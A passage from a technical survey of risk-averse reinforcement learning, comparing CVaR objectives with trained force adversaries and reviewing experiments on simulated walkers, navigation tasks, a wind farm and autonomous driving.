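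Nested CVaR gives the opponent a new budget of 2.5 at every step, so it can force both losses, and the gambles are worth 0. Chow and colleagues call this kind of opponent very conservative, because the worst can happen at each step. The per-state tail rule also restores the full budget whenever the agent chooses an action, but the opponent must make that budget last for the rest of the episode. The per-state agent takes the sure 0.01 in the second state because it guards against an opponent with a budget of 2.5, while the opponent in the whole-episode problem would have 1.25 left.

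Suppose a simulator has the correct rewards, but the real transition probabilities are the simulator's multiplied by factors whose product never exceeds 10 on any path. The result then implies that the policy's real mean return is at least its whole-episode CVaR at α = 0.1 in the simulator.

This covers some errors much better than others. For example, the walker might slip with probability 2% per step, instead of 1% as in the simulator. If a slip ends the episode, any given path is at most twice as likely as in the simulator, well within the budget. If the walker recovers and goes on for 1,000 steps, it slips 20 times on average, and an episode with 20 slips is about 50 times as likely as in the simulator, which exceeds the budget. A lasting change such as a slippery floor therefore uses up the budget quickly, even when it only makes familiar events more frequent.

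Chow and colleagues tested robustness on a grid of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, where a robot moved in a random direction 5% of the time. They computed the policies on the original map, then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5. Over 400 runs, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the cautious policy (α = 0.11) failed five times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's average cost was 18.9, compared with 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy. Because the costs are discounted, this small gap corresponds to roughly ten extra moves on a route of about fifty.

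The theorem doesn't explain this large improvement. An obstacle in a previously free cell makes a collision there possible, but multiplying a probability of zero can't make it positive. More likely, the random moves led the policy to keep its distance from obstacles, and that distance also helped when the obstacles moved. A source of randomness can therefore protect against an error outside the budget if the same precaution works against both.

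The algorithm that computed these policies tracks the current risk level, which changes as the opponent uses its budget. In the two-gamble example, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after the first loss. Hau and colleagues proved that this approach correctly evaluates a fixed policy but can fail to find the best one, however finely the levels are divided. The algorithm in effect lets the agent choose its actions after seeing how the opponent has divided the budget, whereas a real policy must be fixed first. Godbout and Durand found a task in which no single level-dependent policy is best for every starting level, so they recommend training a separate policy for each. The threshold method of Bäuerle and Ott does not have this problem, and CVaR still equals the worst-case mean.

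### An adversary that applies forces

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the 2017 method of Pinto and colleagues, trains an actual opponent with its own neural network. The two players form a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big]$$

The policy μ chooses the robot's torques a, and the adversary ν chooses the forces b. Training alternates between two phases:

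1. The adversary stays fixed. The robot runs a batch of episodes under its forces, an ordinary policy-gradient method improves the policy, and this repeats for a set number of rounds.
2. The policy stays fixed. The adversary trains in the same way on new episodes, with the sign of the reward reversed.

Pinto and colleagues ran 500 such iterations on most tasks. They rejected a fixed adversary because the policy could learn to counter only that adversary's forces.

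The designer chooses where the forces act, and can use knowledge of the robot's weak points to do so. The forces act on the walker's feet, the hopper's foot, the half-cheetah's torso and both feet, and the centre of the pole in the inverted-pendulum task. The designer also caps the force, and the adversary may apply the maximum at every step.

The trained adversaries used their forces selectively. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of motion, so the cart had to go even faster to stay beneath it. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, since the cart could slow down. The hopper's adversary pushed horizontally against the motion when the hopper was in the air and reduced the grip when the foot touched the ground.

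At an equilibrium of this game, neither player could do better by changing its policy alone. Pinto and colleagues didn't compute one because the exact method they considered takes time exponential in the number of actions. Alternating training only aims to approach an equilibrium. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) attributes the difficulty of finding one to the problem being nonconvex for one player and nonconcave for the other, so standard guarantees do not apply.

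Later work found that imbalance between the players matters. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pan, Seita and colleagues trained a simulated racing car against an adversary that sometimes took over the controls. The driver never earned any reward if the adversary joined at the start, so they let the driver learn basic skills first. Variants of the 2017 method also did badly in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), probably because the adversary had become too strong for the driver to recover. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), Huang, Xu and colleagues warn that simultaneous zero-sum play can produce overly conservative policies. They let the policy move first and anticipate the adversary's response, and adjust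 the adversary's objective so that its challenges remain solvable.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, still report the problem nine years after the original method. Their simulated walker spent much of its training near the ground, where it barely moved and learned little. To address this, they changed the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) is positive when, for example, the torso is too low. This gives the adversary less reason to keep pushing a walker that is already falling. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the walker's reward does not include R(s). Over five training runs on a walking task, the change gave higher returns and less variation than leaving the adversary unchanged. Encouraging attacks on an unstable walker made training much worse. "Risk" in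 this method refers to the walker's posture, not to the tail of a return distribution.

Wu and colleagues observe that the adversary's disturbances also widen the gap between the twin critics' estimates, which makes the training target too low because it uses the lower of the two. They add a penalty for the squared difference between the estimates.

### What each opponent can change

| | Opponent implied by CVaR | Force adversary |
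| --- | --- | --- |
| What it changes | Probabilities of outcomes that can already occur | The robot's motion, at points the designer chose |
| What limits it | A factor of 1/α, shared across the whole episode | A maximum force, available in full at every step |
| Can it cause outcomes that the undisturbed simulator never produces? | No | Yes |
| How the algorithm finds its best play | Averages the worst α share of the learned returns | Trains a second network, which only approaches the best play |

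The CVaR column describes whole-episode CVaR. Under the per-state rule, the budget resets in every state. CVaR has a practical advantage in the last row because a distributional critic removes the need for a second network. The actor still has to find a good policy, and an inaccurate critic gives the wrong worst case.

Each opponent can do harm that the other cannot. In the danger-zone task of Ma and colleagues, a point mass at the centre of the zone receives a penalty of 10 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the CVaR opponent can make one such penalty certain. A force adversary cannot influence the draw, but it can push the point mass into the zone from a path that would never have entered it.

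### A simulator without chance

The difference is clearest when nothing is random. With deterministic dynamics, a fixed starting state and a deterministic policy, the return is a single number. Its probability must stay 1, so the CVaR adversary cannot change the score. Every other distortion measure also gives that number, because its weights add up to 1.

Suppose a walker in such a simulator can lift its feet by 1 centimetre and earn 110, or by 5 centimetres and earn 100. It never trips with either gait. An agent that maximises CVaR chooses the low step at every α, as a risk-neutral agent does. Now add an adversary that can push a foot down by 2 centimetres at the wrong moment. The low-stepping walker trips and earns 20, while the high-stepping walker still earns 95, so training against this adversary favours the high step.

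Random starting states change this conclusion little. They make the whole-episode return vary, so the opponent can make unfavourable starts more likely. In a deterministic simulator, however, a policy that maximises the return from every state earns at least as much as any other policy from every start. By monotonicity, it also has the highest possible score under every distortion measure. Another policy could be better under CVaR only if the network were too limited to do well from all starts and had to trade returns from some starts against returns from others. A per-state critic receives the starting state as an input, so its return distribution doesn't include this variation.

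In a method like risk-averse SDPG, exploration noise affects which steps enter the replay buffer, but the critic's targets use the policy's actions without that noise.

An RDSAC policy draws its actions at random, so its return varies even in a deterministic simulator, and the CVaR opponent can make unlucky draws more likely. Low steps would then score worse under CVaR if the policy's own random torques sometimes caused a trip. Godbout and Durand distinguish between risk from the environment and risk that the policy creates by randomising, and they exclude the second by restricting their analysis to deterministic policies.

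This pressure is weak over a long episode. Suppose each action contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the return falls in proportion to the total noise in one direction. A budget of 10 can shift the average action by about 1.75σ in a one-step episode, but by only about 0.055σ per step in a 1,000-step episode. A force adversary can push with full strength at every step. The pressure from CVaR also fades as the policy becomes less random.

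In practice, the spread of returns caused by the critic's own errors can still change the policy. The definition of CVaR gives no reason to expect such a policy to cope better with noisy actions, so experiments have to test whether it does.

### Does a force limit correspond to a level α?

Pinto and colleagues present their method as a way to optimise the CVaR of expected returns across possible dynamics. They use the adversary's maximum force in place of α, and write that a stronger adversary means optimising for lower percentiles.

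The substitution changes the objective. The worst α share of possible dynamics is defined only if those dynamics have probabilities, and the method assigns none. The game's objective is also the minimum return over all adversaries within the force limit, not an average over the harmful ones. Raising the limit permits more disturbances, but the objective is still the minimum over them.

No fixed table can convert an adversary's force limit into a CVaR level α, because the matching level depends on the policy. In an invented example, the real disturbance is a constant push, equally likely to have any strength between 0 and 5, and the adversary's limit is 3. One policy returns 100 minus 10 times the push. Its worst return within the limit is 70, which equals its CVaR at α = 0.8, a mildly cautious level. Another policy returns 90 for pushes up to 4 and 40 for stronger ones. Its worst return within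 the limit is 90, because the adversary can't push hard enough to cause the drop. No α matches that return, since CVaR can't exceed the policy's mean return of 80.

The mismatch becomes enormous if the pushes vary from step to step. Suppose the simulator applied an independent random push at each of 1,000 steps. To keep every push within its most harmful tenth, the CVaR opponent would need a factor of 10 at each step, or a total budget of 10 to the power 1,000. A force adversary with the same range could do this without any such budget. Matching it would require a CVaR level of 10 to the power −1,000, which is too close to zero for any critic to estimate the tail.

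Pan and colleagues object that the 2017 method optimises only the expected return and includes no explicit model of risk. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, argue that the CVaR objective is informal because nobody can link a range of forces to a specific α. They also criticise limits that apply separately at each step. A high limit can make the policy too conservative, since the adversary may reach it at every step, and a low one may provide little robustness. These objections concern what the 2017 method optimises and do not imply that its policies are fragile when mass or friction changes.

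### A learned adversary with a matched budget

ACReL, the method of Godbout and colleagues, trains an adversary that obeys the budget of Chow and colleagues. After the agent has chosen an action, the adversary sees the probabilities of the possible next states and the remaining budget ηₜ. It multiplies the probabilities by factors of at most ηₜ, the next state is drawn, and the budget becomes

$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t}{\delta_t(s_{t+1})}$$

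Suppose the adversary has a budget of 10 and raises the probability of a slip from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of 5. If the walker slips, the budget for later steps falls to 2. If the attempt fails and the walker stays upright, the budget grows to 18, because the adversary had reduced the probability of staying upright from 0.9 to 0.5.

The adversary's starting budget is 1/α, so the designer can choose the CVaR level α directly. Godbout and colleagues state that at an equilibrium of the game, the agent's policy has the highest CVaR at that level, and that if the players are within ε of an equilibrium, the policy's CVaR is within ε of the best. The second result follows almost immediately from the definition, since "within ε" already means that the agent's worst-case mean is that close to the optimum. It doesn't show that training will bring the players that close to an equilibrium.

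The equality holds for deterministic policies, but it can fail for random ones, which the experiments trained. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin between an action that always returns 0 and one that always returns 10. The CVaR of its return at α = 0.4 is 0. In the game, however, the adversary moves only after the coin has landed, when no uncertainty remains, so the worst-case mean is 5. Restricting the agent to deterministic policies would avoid this but may leave the game without an equilibrium. An equilibrium requires the same result whichever player commits first, and the counterexample from Hau and colleagues appears to be a task in which the order matters.

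Godbout and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the rewards and transition functions are smooth and convex, and they acknowledge that convexity is a restrictive assumption. They conclude from it that the expected return is convex in the agent's policy and concave in the adversary's, but an agent that maximises return needs the reverse. With neural networks, the return would not generally satisfy either condition in the network parameters. The proof also assumes that the adversary finds its best response before each agent update, while the implementation gives the adversary two updates and uses an approximate gradient.

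Their experiments use a small grid in which an agent must go around a pool of lava. The reward is −0.035 for each step, 1 for reaching the goal, and −1 for entering the lava, which ends the episode. With probability 0.1 the agent makes a random move. They trained with α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01, which correspond to budgets of 1, 25 and 100. If the random moves are evenly divided among four directions, an agent beside the lava slips into it with probability 0.025. A budget of 25 can raise this probability to 0.625. A budget of 100 can make the slip certain, which takes a factor of 40 and leaves a budget of 2.5.

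The learned adversary used most of its budget near the start, which is close to the lava. With a larger budget, it also interfered less than chance while the agent was far from danger, which restored some of the budget, and then used it when the agent came near the lava again before the goal. Godbout and colleagues first let the adversary control the full distribution of next states, but that didn't train well, so they had it change the probabilities of the four moves instead.

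They compared ACReL with the CVaR version of IQN, which follows the per-state rule. Both took more cautious routes as α fell. At α = 0.04, ACReL came closer to the reference route, and at the other two values of α both methods were slightly too cautious. The reference routes came from the algorithm of Chow and colleagues, which Hau and colleagues later showed can fail to find the best policy, so the routes are a less certain standard than they appeared in 2021.

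Some runs failed outright, with the agent walking to a wall and staying there until time ran out. These are the failures out of ten runs:

| Method and training length | α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN with CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN with CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

At α = 1 the budget is 1, so ACReL's adversary cannot change anything, and any difference comes from the underlying learning algorithms. The gap is clearest at α = 0.01 after 5 million steps, and it narrows when IQN trains for twice as long. The count also excludes agents that learned to jump straight into the lava, which carries a total penalty of 1.07, compared with 1.40 for waiting at the wall.

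The grid has four discrete actions, so the experiments don't show whether a matched budget would help a walker. The theory permits continuous states and actions, but it requires random transitions whose probabilities the adversary can read and change. A standard MuJoCo task has no random transitions, so an experimenter would first have to add some, such as random forces, and choose their probabilities.

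## How cautious the trained policies become

A policy can be cautious because its objective rewards caution or because training never produced anything bolder. Either cause can produce a walker that hardly moves, so a test has to distinguish the two causes. The tests below all use the nominal dynamics, the same as in training.

### Measuring caution

Three measurements are useful for judging how cautious a policy has become. The first is how much mean return a risk-averse policy loses compared with a risk-neutral policy from the same algorithm. The second is how much tail return it gains, usually measured as the CVaR over a fresh set of test episodes. The third is the share of episodes in which the agent finishes its task, since a robot can avoid falling by staying still.

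With perfect training, a risk-averse agent's mean return would be no higher than the neutral agent's, and its CVaR would be no lower. If the risk-averse agent has a higher mean, the neutral agent has not reached its optimum, as in Moghimi and Ku's tests. If the risk-averse agent has a lower CVaR, training probably failed, though the per-state rule can have the same effect.

In small problems, risk-averse policies tend to be more cautious, as expected. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) compares a risk-averse policy (α = 0.1) with a risk-neutral one (α = 1) in Cliffwalk, a grid in which the short route runs along a cliff. The risk-averse policy took the safe path and had a stable cost, while the risk-neutral policy's cost varied widely.

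### Risky Mass Point and Risky Ant

Ma and colleagues tested RDSAC on two navigation tasks. In Risky Mass Point, a point starts at random coordinates between 0.3 and 1 and has up to 100 steps to reach a small circle at the origin. A danger zone of radius 0.3 surrounds the position (0.5, 0.5). At distance d from its centre, the probability of a penalty of 10 is

$$p=0.1\,e^{-4(d/0.3)^2}$$

The risk is 10% at the centre, 3.7% halfway out and 0.2% at the edge. Cutting across the edge is therefore almost safe, so a careful agent needs only a short detour.

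Risky Ant replaces the point with a four-legged robot, which must learn to walk as well as navigate. The playground measures 10 by 10, the danger zone has a radius of 3, and the penalty is 200. Episodes last up to 200 steps.

For each score, Ma and colleagues trained five agents from different random seeds, for 200,000 steps in the first task and 3 million in the second. They tested each agent over 100 episodes, so "worst tenth" here means the worst ten episodes of each run:

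| Score maximised | Mass Point, mean | Mass Point, worst tenth | Ant, mean | Ant, worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean (neutral) | −7.20 ± 0.14 | −13.61 ± 0.91 | −441.5 ± 33.8 | −813.0 ± 111.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | −7.13 ± 0.08 | −11.04 ± 0.41 | −427.1 ± 8.6 | −775.5 ± 24.8 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −7.35 ± 0.09 | −10.80 ± 0.20 | −920.5 ± 375.1 | −1622.9 ± 673.3 |
| Wang, λ = 0.75 | −7.12 ± 0.09 | −11.28 ± 0.51 | −383.5 ± 10.5 | −650.8 ± 35.9 |
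| CPW, η = 0.71 | −7.16 ± 0.11 | −12.89 ± 0.61 | −423.4 ± 19.2 | −779.0 ± 27.2 |
| Mean-semideviation, c = 1 | −7.20 ± 0.10 | −11.01 ± 0.34 | −396.8 ± 10.4 | −717.5 ± 30.7 |

In Risky Mass Point, CVaR at 0.1 raised the return on the worst tenth of episodes by 2.8 and lowered the mean by 0.15, about the size of the spread between runs. The worst single episode also improved, from −19.3 to −14.2 on average. CVaR at 0.25 did best on the worst quarter of episodes, so each level did best on its own measure, though the two were close. Some of the remaining low returns probably come from starts far from the goal, which no policy can avoid.

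In Risky Ant, the agent trained with CVaR at 0.1 did about twice as badly as the risk-neutral agent on the metric it was meant to improve. The agent trained with the Wang risk measure was best on every metric, including the worst single episode. Ma and colleagues write that CPW did worse than all the other risk measures, but in their figures it is level with CVaR at 0.25 and far ahead of CVaR at 0.1.

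Surprisingly, every risk-averse agent except CVaR at 0.1 had a higher mean return than the neutral agent. The Wang agent's mean was higher by 58, well beyond the spread. The neutral agent therefore had not found the policy with the highest mean, so the experiment cannot measure how much caution lowers the mean.

Reward clipping may be part of the reason. If Ma and colleagues clipped rewards in this task too, the agents trained with a penalty of 10 instead of 200. A neutral agent would then enter the danger zone too readily, and a mildly risk-averse score would partly correct this by giving penalties more weight. In Risky Mass Point the penalty is already only 10, so clipping changes little, and the risk-averse agents had no clear advantage in the mean. The explanation fits both tasks, but they did not test it.

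### Why the narrowest tail failed

Ma and colleagues write that the CVaR agent at 0.1 failed to finish the navigation task within the training time. They attribute this to poor exploration, because CVaR at that level gives too little weight to the better returns.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the ant's return is −900 if it never reaches the goal and −300 if it does, and a better gait would raise its success rate from 5% to 50%. The mean would rise from −870 to −600, and the Wang score at 0.75 from −895 to −764. CVaR at 0.1 would stay at −900, because the worst tenth of episodes are failures with either gait. It rises only when more than 90% of episodes succeed, and CVaR at 0.25 only when more than 75% do. Maximising CVaR at 0.1 therefore does not favour the better gait, and without that gait the agent rarely collects experience near the goal.

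The real task is less extreme because its reward depends on the distance to the goal, so walking part of the way increases the agent's return even in a failed episode. Ma and colleagues also don't report measurements of where the agents went during training, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

The spread between runs suggests some kind of training failure. If successfully optimizing the objective led to a mean of −920, all five runs should have ended near that value. Instead they have a spread of 375, against 34 or less for every other score. Two runs near −460 and three near −1,230 would produce about the same mean and spread, so some agents may have learned the task while others did not. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give results for individual runs. With only five runs, the gap to the neutral agent in the worst tenth is about 2.7 standard errors (if the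 ± figures are standard deviations), so its true size is very uncertain.

Other causes could have contributed. Clipping, the per-state rule and the minimum over twin critics affected all the agents, so they don't easily explain why only one score failed, although the last two may do more harm when the tail is narrow. Poor tail estimates are a stronger candidate, because the critic learns the worst tenth from far fewer levels than the worst quarter. Starting the CVaR agent from a trained neutral policy that can already reach the goal could help separate poor exploration from poor tail estimates. If the agent still reached the goal and avoided the danger zone, poor exploration was probably the problem.

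### Gradients that discard good episodes

A related failure affects methods that optimise whole-episode CVaR without a distributional critic. They run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α and adjust the policy to make those episodes less likely. At α = 0.1 with 20 episodes per batch, each update uses only two episodes.

*Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk* (Luo, 2024) gives two reasons for the resulting inefficiency. The method ignores most episodes, including successes it could learn from. The gradient can also vanish, because the method weights each remaining episode by its return minus the α-quantile. If all the worst episodes have the same return, as when an untrained agent repeatedly runs out of time, every weight is zero.

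Luo's remedy was to combine a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, reasoning that many tasks require caution in only some states. All the episodes can then contribute to training. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) offers a later remedy, which is to maximise a weighted sum of CVaR and the average quantile below α. These two terms are equal by definition, so the objective is still CVaR, but the average of quantiles allows a different estimate of the gradient. The quantiles of an episode's return, unlike its CVaR, satisfy a recursion from one step to the next, so the agent can learn from every step of every episode.

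For each episode, the method works roughly as follows:

1. It draws a quantile level between 0 and α.
2. After each reward, it computes how much return the agent still needs to match that quantile, and finds the level at which the critic predicts this amount. That becomes the level for the next step.
3. It compares the reward plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state with the predicted quantile for the current state. In the simplest version, an action at level 0.1 scores +0.1 if the outcome reaches the quantile and −0.9 if it falls short.
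4. It adds the gradient from these scores to the ordinary CVaR gradient.

Good outcomes now contribute a small positive signal instead of none. The scores average zero when 10% of outcomes fall short, so training reinforces an action if it makes shortfalls rarer than that. The trained policy depends only on the current state, so it doesn't need the running level.

Luo and Delage tested this on three tasks with ten runs each, updating the policy after every 20 episodes. One task was a maze whose short path crosses a cell where the reward has a standard deviation of 30. With α = 0.1, the ordinary CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping, a rival method that counts returns only up to a cap, reached high returns but did not always settle on the safe path, while the quantile method quickly settled on it in every run.

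In the second task, a lunar lander receives a random bonus or penalty if it lands on the right. At α = 0.2, only the quantile method landed on the left almost every time, and it had the highest CVaR. Luo's policy mixture did only slightly better than the ordinary CVaR gradient.

The third task is an inverted pendulum with a noisy region, similar to the one in their study of nested risk. The ordinary CVaR gradient learned slowly, although its policy stayed out of the noisy region. Avoidance alone does not show that a policy is cautious, because an agent that drops the pole early has little time to enter the region. The quantile method achieved a high return and also strongly avoided the region.

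The noise in the lander and pendulum tasks has a mean of zero, so avoiding it does not lower the mean return. In the pendulum task, 300 steps on either side have the same mean return, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is about 58 on the noisy side and 300 on the quiet side. These two tasks therefore measure whether an agent learns to avoid risk, but not how much mean return it would give up to do so. Luo and Delage left out Ant and HalfCheetah because agents there can earn high returns while wandering near the start, which makes caution hard to recognise.

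They have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, and their comparison includes no per-state distributional agent such as RDSAC. RDSAC's critic already learns from both good and bad outcomes, and only its actor ignores the good ones, so a similar change could help RDSAC less.

### Tightening the level during training

If a narrow tail hinders early learning, one could begin with mild risk aversion and lower α gradually. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this schedule in a guarded maze with a risky short path and a safe long one. The schedule let the agent learn from episodes on the long path, which the ordinary CVaR gradient had missed. But the agent preferred the short path while α was high, and by the time α was low enough for it to avoid that path, it had stopped trying the long one and so couldn't learn it.

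The agent found and preferred the safe path only when training combined the schedule with oversampling of risky conditions. Luo and Delage point out that oversampling requires at least partial control over the environment's randomness. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but usually impossible on a real robot.

*Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a schedule that starts risk-seeking and moves to the target risk level sped up learning and improved final performance in SMAC, a set of StarCraft combat scenarios. Longer schedules did worse because the agents kept exploring instead of settling on a policy. The tasks reward winning battles, so the result is weak evidence about the tail of the return.

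These two studies suggest different conclusions, and neither involves a robot with continuous torques. A schedule may help an agent learn basic skills, but it can also commit the agent to a risky solution before the agent becomes cautious.

### A wind farm that can move the price

The recent study *Every minute counts* measures the trade-off between mean and tail outcomes outside robotics. It simulates a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm using Belgian data from 2022 and 2023. When the grid has too much power, the price for unscheduled output can turn negative, and the farm saves money by reducing its production, or curtailing. The final price is known only at the end of each 15-minute period. The farm is also large enough to affect that price, so too much curtailment can turn a negative price positive and the expected saving into a loss. The study calls this an overshoot.

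The researchers trained five risk-neutral agents for 200,000 episodes, then fine-tuned each for another 50,000 with CVaR at α = 0.05 or 0.01. A similar warm start could have tested the exploration explanation in Risky Ant. Average performance did not collapse, even at α = 0.01, but this task is much easier to explore than Risky Ant, with one control and episodes of 15 steps.

Over six months of test data, the risk-neutral agents earned an average of €0.12 per installed megawatt per period, while a farm without control lost €3.22. The two risk-averse versions earned €0.07 and €0.09. The larger shortfall, €0.05, was about the same as the spread between runs. The risk-averse versions did not significantly improve on the risk-neutral agents in the overall tail measures.

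After fine-tuning, overshoots fell by 16% at α = 0.05 and by 27% at α = 0.01, and the farm spent 11% and 15% less time curtailed, respectively. Overshoots fell by up to 50% in the runs that had the most of them, but changed only marginally in the others. Some of this difference may be regression to the mean. The study also has no risk-neutral agents with the same extra training for comparison, so the extra training itself could explain part of the change, although profits had levelled off long before fine-tuning began.

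The change may not have shown up in the tail measures because the agent can't control many of the worst losses. If the wind is weaker than forecast and the price is high, the farm has to pay for the missing power, and curtailment would make the shortage worse, so these losses stay in the tail whatever the agent does. When the researchers separated the periods by forecast error and price, the risk-averse agents had slightly smaller tail losses in two of the three groups where control could matter, and mixed results in the third.

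The critic's 32 quantiles may also have been too few. If their levels are evenly spaced, CVaR at 0.01 depends on only one quantile and CVaR at 0.05 on two.

### Choosing a measure and a level

Ma and colleagues recommend Wang and mean-semideviation based on results in Risky Ant, but the measures they compared differ in strength as well as shape. If returns were normally distributed, mean-semideviation with c = 1 would subtract 0.71 standard deviations from the mean and Wang at 0.75 would subtract 0.75. CVaR would subtract 1.27 at α = 0.25 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. The two measures that scored best in Risky Ant were therefore the mildest of these four, about as strong as CVaR at α = 0.55. Ma and colleagues tested neither CVaR at 0.5 nor a Wang shift of 1.75, so the advantage could come from mildness alone.

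One reason to still prefer Wang or mean-CVaR early in training is that both keep some weight on good outcomes. With Wang at 0.75, the best tenth of returns gets about 2% of the total weight.

The best level of caution depends on the task. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared CVaR levels in steps of 0.1 on a simple task with wind, and concluded that even there users could not easily identify the right one. For a task that an agent learns easily, such as Risky Mass Point, CVaR at 0.1 is a reasonable choice if the worst tenth of outcomes matters most. For a robot that still has to learn to walk, the evidence favours a mild score such as Wang at 0.75, although it comes from one task and five runs per score. Given the wind-farm results, fine-tuning a trained neutral policy at a stricter level is a plausible next step. The stricter version is worth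 keeping only if it beats the neutral policy on the chosen tail measure across several runs, which CVaR at 0.1 did not do in Risky Ant.

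## Tests of risk-averse critics under changed dynamics

A policy can be cautious in its training simulator and still fail when traffic is faster, the floor is slippery or the motors respond late. CVaR guards only against bad events that could already happen in training, so it matters whether the simulator included randomness similar to the change. It also matters whether the researchers chose the risk level after seeing the test results, because a designer would have to choose it beforehand.

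### Faster and denser traffic

In 2019, Tang and colleagues tested worst-case policy gradients on two manoeuvres in a two-dimensional driving simulator, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a merge onto a highway. The agent sees the positions, headings and speeds of the nearest cars and sets only its own acceleration, while a separate controller steers. The other cars drive at random speeds. When the agent comes close, each may ignore it or speed up, and in the merge may also yield. A collision earns −50 and an unfinished manoeuvre earns 0. A completed turn earns between 10 and 60, depending on how soon it ends.

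The agent trained for 5,000 episodes of up to 30 seconds each. For the test, Tang and colleagues raised the top speed of the other cars by up to 15 metres per second and made new cars appear more often, up to eight times as often in the turn and three times as often in the merge. For each manoeuvre, they ran 100 trials at each of six combinations of speed and frequency, using the same network for every risk level.

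The comparison includes four agents that maximise the mean return. DDPG is the method that worst-case policy gradients extends, and D4PG is DDPG with a distributional critic. C51 is the distributional method that Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The ranges cover the six combinations:

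| Agent | Turn, training traffic: collisions | Turn, changed traffic: collisions | Turn, changed traffic: success | Merge, training traffic: collisions | Merge, changed traffic: collisions | Merge, changed traffic: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| α = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| α = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
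| α = 0.6 | 2% | 0–3% | 97–100% | 0% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 15% | 15–26% | 74–85% | 8% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 0% | 6–20% | 80–94% | 0% | 1–5% | 95–99% |
| PPO | 4% | 15–49% | 51–85% | 0% | 24–40% | 59–76% |
| C51 | 2% | 4–14% | 86–96% | 0% | 5–9% | 91–95% |
| D4PG | 2% | 1–5% | 95–99% | 6% | 8–14% | 86–92% |

At cautious settings (α = 0.3 and below), the agent completed all 600 left turns at each level without a collision. DDPG never collided in training traffic but collided in 14% of turns in changed traffic. D4PG's collision rate rose only from 2% to 3%. Tang and colleagues write that all the baselines got significantly worse, but that isn't true of D4PG in the left turn.

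In the merging task, the most cautious policies had few collisions because they rarely merged. At α = 0.02, success fell from 100% in training traffic to 4% when the other cars' top speed rose by 5 metres per second. In the other 96% of trials, the episode ended before the agent had merged. Tang and colleagues describe their policies as avoiding collisions "while keeping the success rate high", which is accurate for the turning task but not for the merging task.

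The objective may reward waiting forever. With a top speed 10 metres per second higher and three times the traffic, DDPG collided in 4% of trials. If a merge takes ten seconds and earns about 15, DDPG's mean return would be about 12.5, ignoring discounting, but its CVaR at 0.1, the average of its worst tenth of outcomes, would be about −11. A car that never merges scores 0 on both measures, so it ranks above DDPG on CVaR.

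Tang and colleagues had already seen this behaviour before using CVaR. When they tried the simpler method of raising the collision penalty, to 1,000 for example, the resulting policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre at all.

A milder level of risk aversion, α = 0.6, was a better compromise. Across the six merge combinations, this agent collided in 1.5% of trials and merged in 83.5%, while DDPG collided in 3.7% and merged in 96.3%. Whether this agent is better than DDPG depends on how much worse a collision is than a missed merge.

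The agent with α = 1 is a poor risk-neutral baseline. It collided in 15% of turns in training traffic, while DDPG, which also maximises the mean return, never collided. One possible reason is that a small network had to learn every level of α at once. The reward for speed also offsets the penalty for some collisions. If steps last 0.1 seconds, a three-second turn earns 37 and a six-second turn earns 25, so fast turns with 15% collisions and slow turns with none have about the same mean return. Comparing low α with α = 1 therefore exaggerates the benefit of caution, and DDPG is the fairer comparison.

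Training included random speeds and random arrivals, and the changed traffic takes this randomness further. More arrivals only make familiar events more common. In the turn, however, the other cars never exceeded 20 metres per second in training but could reach 35 in the test, and reweighting the training outcomes cannot produce a car at that speed.

Tang and colleagues reported results for all five levels of α and left automatic selection to later work. These results favor an α of 0.3 or less for the turn and about 0.6 for the merge, so a level chosen on the turn could leave the car stuck at the merge. The α labels are uncertain because the printed CVaR formula contains an error. The standard errors cover only the variation between trials, not between training runs.

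They then moved the trained policies, without further training, to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator with different vehicles and law-abiding automatic drivers. These are the results of 100 trials per setting:

| Level | Turn: collisions | Turn: success | Merge: collisions | Merge: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 2% | 83% |
| α = 0.5 | 24% | 76% | 4% | 89% |
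| α = 1 | 42% | 58% | 24% | 76% |

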